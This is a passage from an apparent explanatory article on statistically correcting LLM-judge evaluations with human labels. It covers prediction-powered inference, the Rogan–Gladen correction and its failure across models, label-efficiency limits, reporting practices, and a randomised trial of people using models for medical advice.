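Suppose the judge compares the two models on 1,000 prompts and favours the new one on 62%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or 3 points, so the random choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the new model's lead. The margin doesn't account for the judge's biases.

The team draws 100 more prompts at random from the same source. People and the judge both compare the answers, without the people seeing the judge's choices.

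| | People favour new model | People favour baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge favours new model | 44 | 17 | 61 |
| Judge favours baseline | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The judge and the people disagree on 25 pairs, and the judge's rate is 9 points too high. Prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions, uses this difference to correct the result on the large set. In the notation below, h is the people's rate, j₁₀₀ is the judge's rate on the same 100 prompts, and j₁₀₀₀ is its rate on the large set:

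$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(j_{1000} - j_{100})$$

The simplest version sets λ = 1, which gives 0.52 + 0.62 − 0.61 = 0.53, or 53%. This is the same as subtracting the judge's 9-point error from 62%.

The correction has a margin of error of its own. On the 100 prompts, the judge's choice minus the people's is +1 seventeen times, −1 eight times and 0 otherwise. The variance of this difference is 0.25 − 0.09² = 0.242. Adding the uncertainty from the large set gives

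$$\frac{0.242}{100}+\frac{0.236}{1000}=0.00265$$

The square root is 0.0515, so the margin is 10.1 points. The 100 human labels alone give 52%, plus or minus 9.8 points. The simple correction removes the judge's bias, but the team ends up slightly less certain than if it had used only the human labels.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight that makes the variance smallest:

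$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(h,j)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}$$

Here n is 100 and N is 1,000, and the covariance and variance are those of the single choices. Both sides favour the new model on 44 of the 100 prompts, so the covariance is 0.44 − 0.52 × 0.61 = 0.123. The variance of the judge's choices is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. The weight is then 0.123 / (1.1 × 0.238) = 0.47, and the estimate is 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.01, or 52.5%. Its variance is

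$$\frac{0.2496}{100}-\frac{1}{110}\cdot\frac{0.1228^2}{0.2379}=0.00192$$

which gives a margin of 8.6 points.

| Method | Win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | 62% | ±3.0 |
| People alone, 100 prompts | 52% | ±9.8 |
| Simple correction | 53% | ±10.1 |
| Optimally weighted correction | 52.5% | ±8.6 |

The judge's verdicts raise the estimate in the last row by only half a point. The judge favoured the new model slightly more often on the large set than on the 100 labelled prompts, which suggests that the labelled prompts were slightly unfavourable to the new model, and the increase corrects for that.

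To express the gain in labels, divide the variance of the people's rate by the variance of the weighted estimate: 0.002496 / 0.00192 = 1.30. The 100 labels and the judge together are worth about 130 human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for this number that can be used in planning:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N_{\text{total}})}$$

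where ρ is the correlation between the judge's choices and the people's. In the example ρ² is 0.254, N_lab is 100 and N_total is 1,100, which again gives 130. Having the judge compare a million prompts would raise this only to 134.

The 9-point error has a margin of 9.6 points, so 100 labels are not enough to prove that the judge is biased. But the judge's 3-point margin is valid only if the bias is exactly zero, which nobody has shown. The team can defend an interval from about 44% to 61%, which includes both a useful improvement and a small loss.

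The team would need human labels on about 600 of 10,000 judged prompts to detect a 55% win rate with this judge, compared with 780 labels without a judge.

### Conditions for the correction

The method requires a random sample of prompts for the human labels, because the judge's error on pairs the team picks as interesting may differ from its error on the rest. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled pairs. The judge then does better on those pairs than on others, which makes the correction too small, so any tuning needs a separate set of labels.

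Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison, with an absolute minimum of 15. Thirty labels are enough for the correction to work properly in simulations, but far too few to detect small differences, since on their own they give a margin of error of about 18 points. The same simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.25, so it is barely worth using.

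Perfect agreement on a small labelled set is misleading, because the method then treats the judge as having no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition's labelled set, one where the judge's score is slightly too high and one where it is slightly too low, and disclosing the addition.

Correction can also reveal an improvement that a biased judge's scores hide. In a simulated case from Arawjo, a judge that rewarded length scored a plainer, shorter version of feedback only 0.08 points below the ordinary version on a 25-point scale. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5. A team that trains its model to be concise could miss a real improvement in the same way.

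### Why an old correction may not transfer

Human labels are expensive, so the team may be tempted to reuse a correction from last year's models. A common method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening and appears to allow this. Let q₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge favours the new model when people do, and q₀ the share on which it favours the baseline when people do. If the true win rate is θ, the judge's rate is p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), so

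$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

With the 100 labels above, q₁ is 44/52 = 0.85 and q₀ is 31/48 = 0.65, so a judge's win rate of 62% corresponds to a true rate of 54%, near the other estimates. Now suppose q₁ and q₀ came from labels on last year's models, where both were 0.80. The formula would then give (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 70%. On those models the judge's errors were balanced, which would pull any win rate towards 50%, so the formula adjusts 62% upwards. But the judge's errors now mostly favour the new model, so the corrected rate is less accurate than the raw one.

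*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of failure in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead in percentage points.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
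| One Rogan–Gladen correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same correction across models made the error much larger, and the corrected estimate's margin of error still contained no values with the correct sign. The error grew because the correction formula divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller this denominator is, the more it magnifies any mismatch between the models. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

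Using labels for each model correctly identified which model was ahead but overstated its lead, and three of the four intervals that Fiedler computed this way did not contain the true value. Statistical methods can't fully correct for a judge this poor. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the models nearly tied, prediction-powered inference gave estimates within about one point of the true value.

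Preference training is a likely cause of such mismatches because it changes the surface features that sway judges, so people should label pairs that include the new model's own answers. The topic also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found good support for a simple correction on retail conversations, but recommends setting corrections separately for each domain and measure, and having people check the safety scores.

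### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method that uses only the two sets of scores has a smaller variance than the weighted correction. However many prompts the judge grades, combining its scores with n human labels can't give a more precise estimate than n / (1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone.

Dorner and colleagues then asked how large ρ² can be when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, the model is right with probability b, and the judge's verdict is correct with probability at most b. Calling every answer right would be correct with probability b, so this judge is no more accurate than a rule that ignores the answers. The paper shows that ρ² is then at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

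Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, so it matches the truth on 90. The judge's ρ² is 0.44, so with its help, 100 human labels are worth at most 180.

The factor of two does not carry over directly to win rates. With a win rate near 50%, the condition would describe a judge that agrees with people about half the time, which is just guessing. Only the general limit applies. If people and judge both split their choices evenly, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1:

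| Agreement rate | ρ² | 100 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 133 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 156 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 278 |

To double the value of the labels, a judge would need to agree with people about 85% of the time, which is roughly the highest agreement rate published. In Dorner and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, GPT-4 did not double the value for any model it judged. On multiple-choice questions, with judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts, only strong judges grading a much weaker model more than doubled the value.

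The method works with any score in place of the judge. In a 2018 study cited by Dorner and colleagues, Chaganty and colleagues tried it with the automatic metrics of the time, which made human labels only about 10% more efficient.

### What to publish with a judge's result

Many papers report that a judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo shows that these tests can find differences that human raters don't, using 860 real essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47), but the averaged scores of six model judges showed a highly significant one (p = 0.0002). The judges' agreement with the raters on a random sample was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer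 significant (p = 0.31).

Higher agreement does not remove the risk of false findings. In simulations of biased judges using rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is plausibly because random variation in a noisy judge's ratings hides its bias, while a precise judge's small bias is consistent enough to look like a real effect in statistical tests.

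Arawjo therefore wants every judge result corrected, however good the agreement looks, and published with the following details:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- how the researchers chose the items for human labels, and who the labellers were
- how they tuned the judge, and on which data
- the value of ρ² between judge and people
- the correction method, the corrected result with its interval, and the effective number of labels

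Fiedler would also report the judge's two error rates for each model, with intervals, and whether the models share a correction. If the error rates are poor or differ between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer. *LLJ Cards* contains 45 questions, including some about the evaluation's audience and the harm that wrong results could do.

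In the invented evaluation, the headline figure would be 52.5%, with an interval from 44% to 61%. The 62% would appear only as the judge's uncorrected rate.

### What users achieve

Rubrics and win rates measure the quality of answers to prewritten messages, but real users must also describe their problem, understand the reply and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested this process in a randomised trial of medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

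| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used models did no better than the control group on either measure. Conversations showed that participants often left out important details and did not always pick up a correct suggestion from the model. Testing the models alone would have missed both problems.

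The trial used models from 2024, and its participants were acting out scenarios, so they may have tried less hard than real patients. It shows how to measure a user's success, but it compared finished products with ordinary sources of information, so it did not measure what preference training contributed.

The team could test actual helpfulness by randomly assigning people to the baseline, the preference-trained model or no model, without telling the first two groups which version they have. It should record whether each person reaches the right decision and how long it takes, and only then ask for a rating. If people rate one version higher but don't reach the right decision more often with it, that version has gained approval without becoming more useful.

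Such a trial needs many people because each person usually sees only one version, so the team loses the precision of paired answers. To detect a rise in right decisions from 40% to 50% with the same 80% power, the team needs about 385 people in each group. For a rise from 40% to 45%, it needs about 1,530. A trial this large is easier to justify for medical or legal advice than for help with a birthday message.
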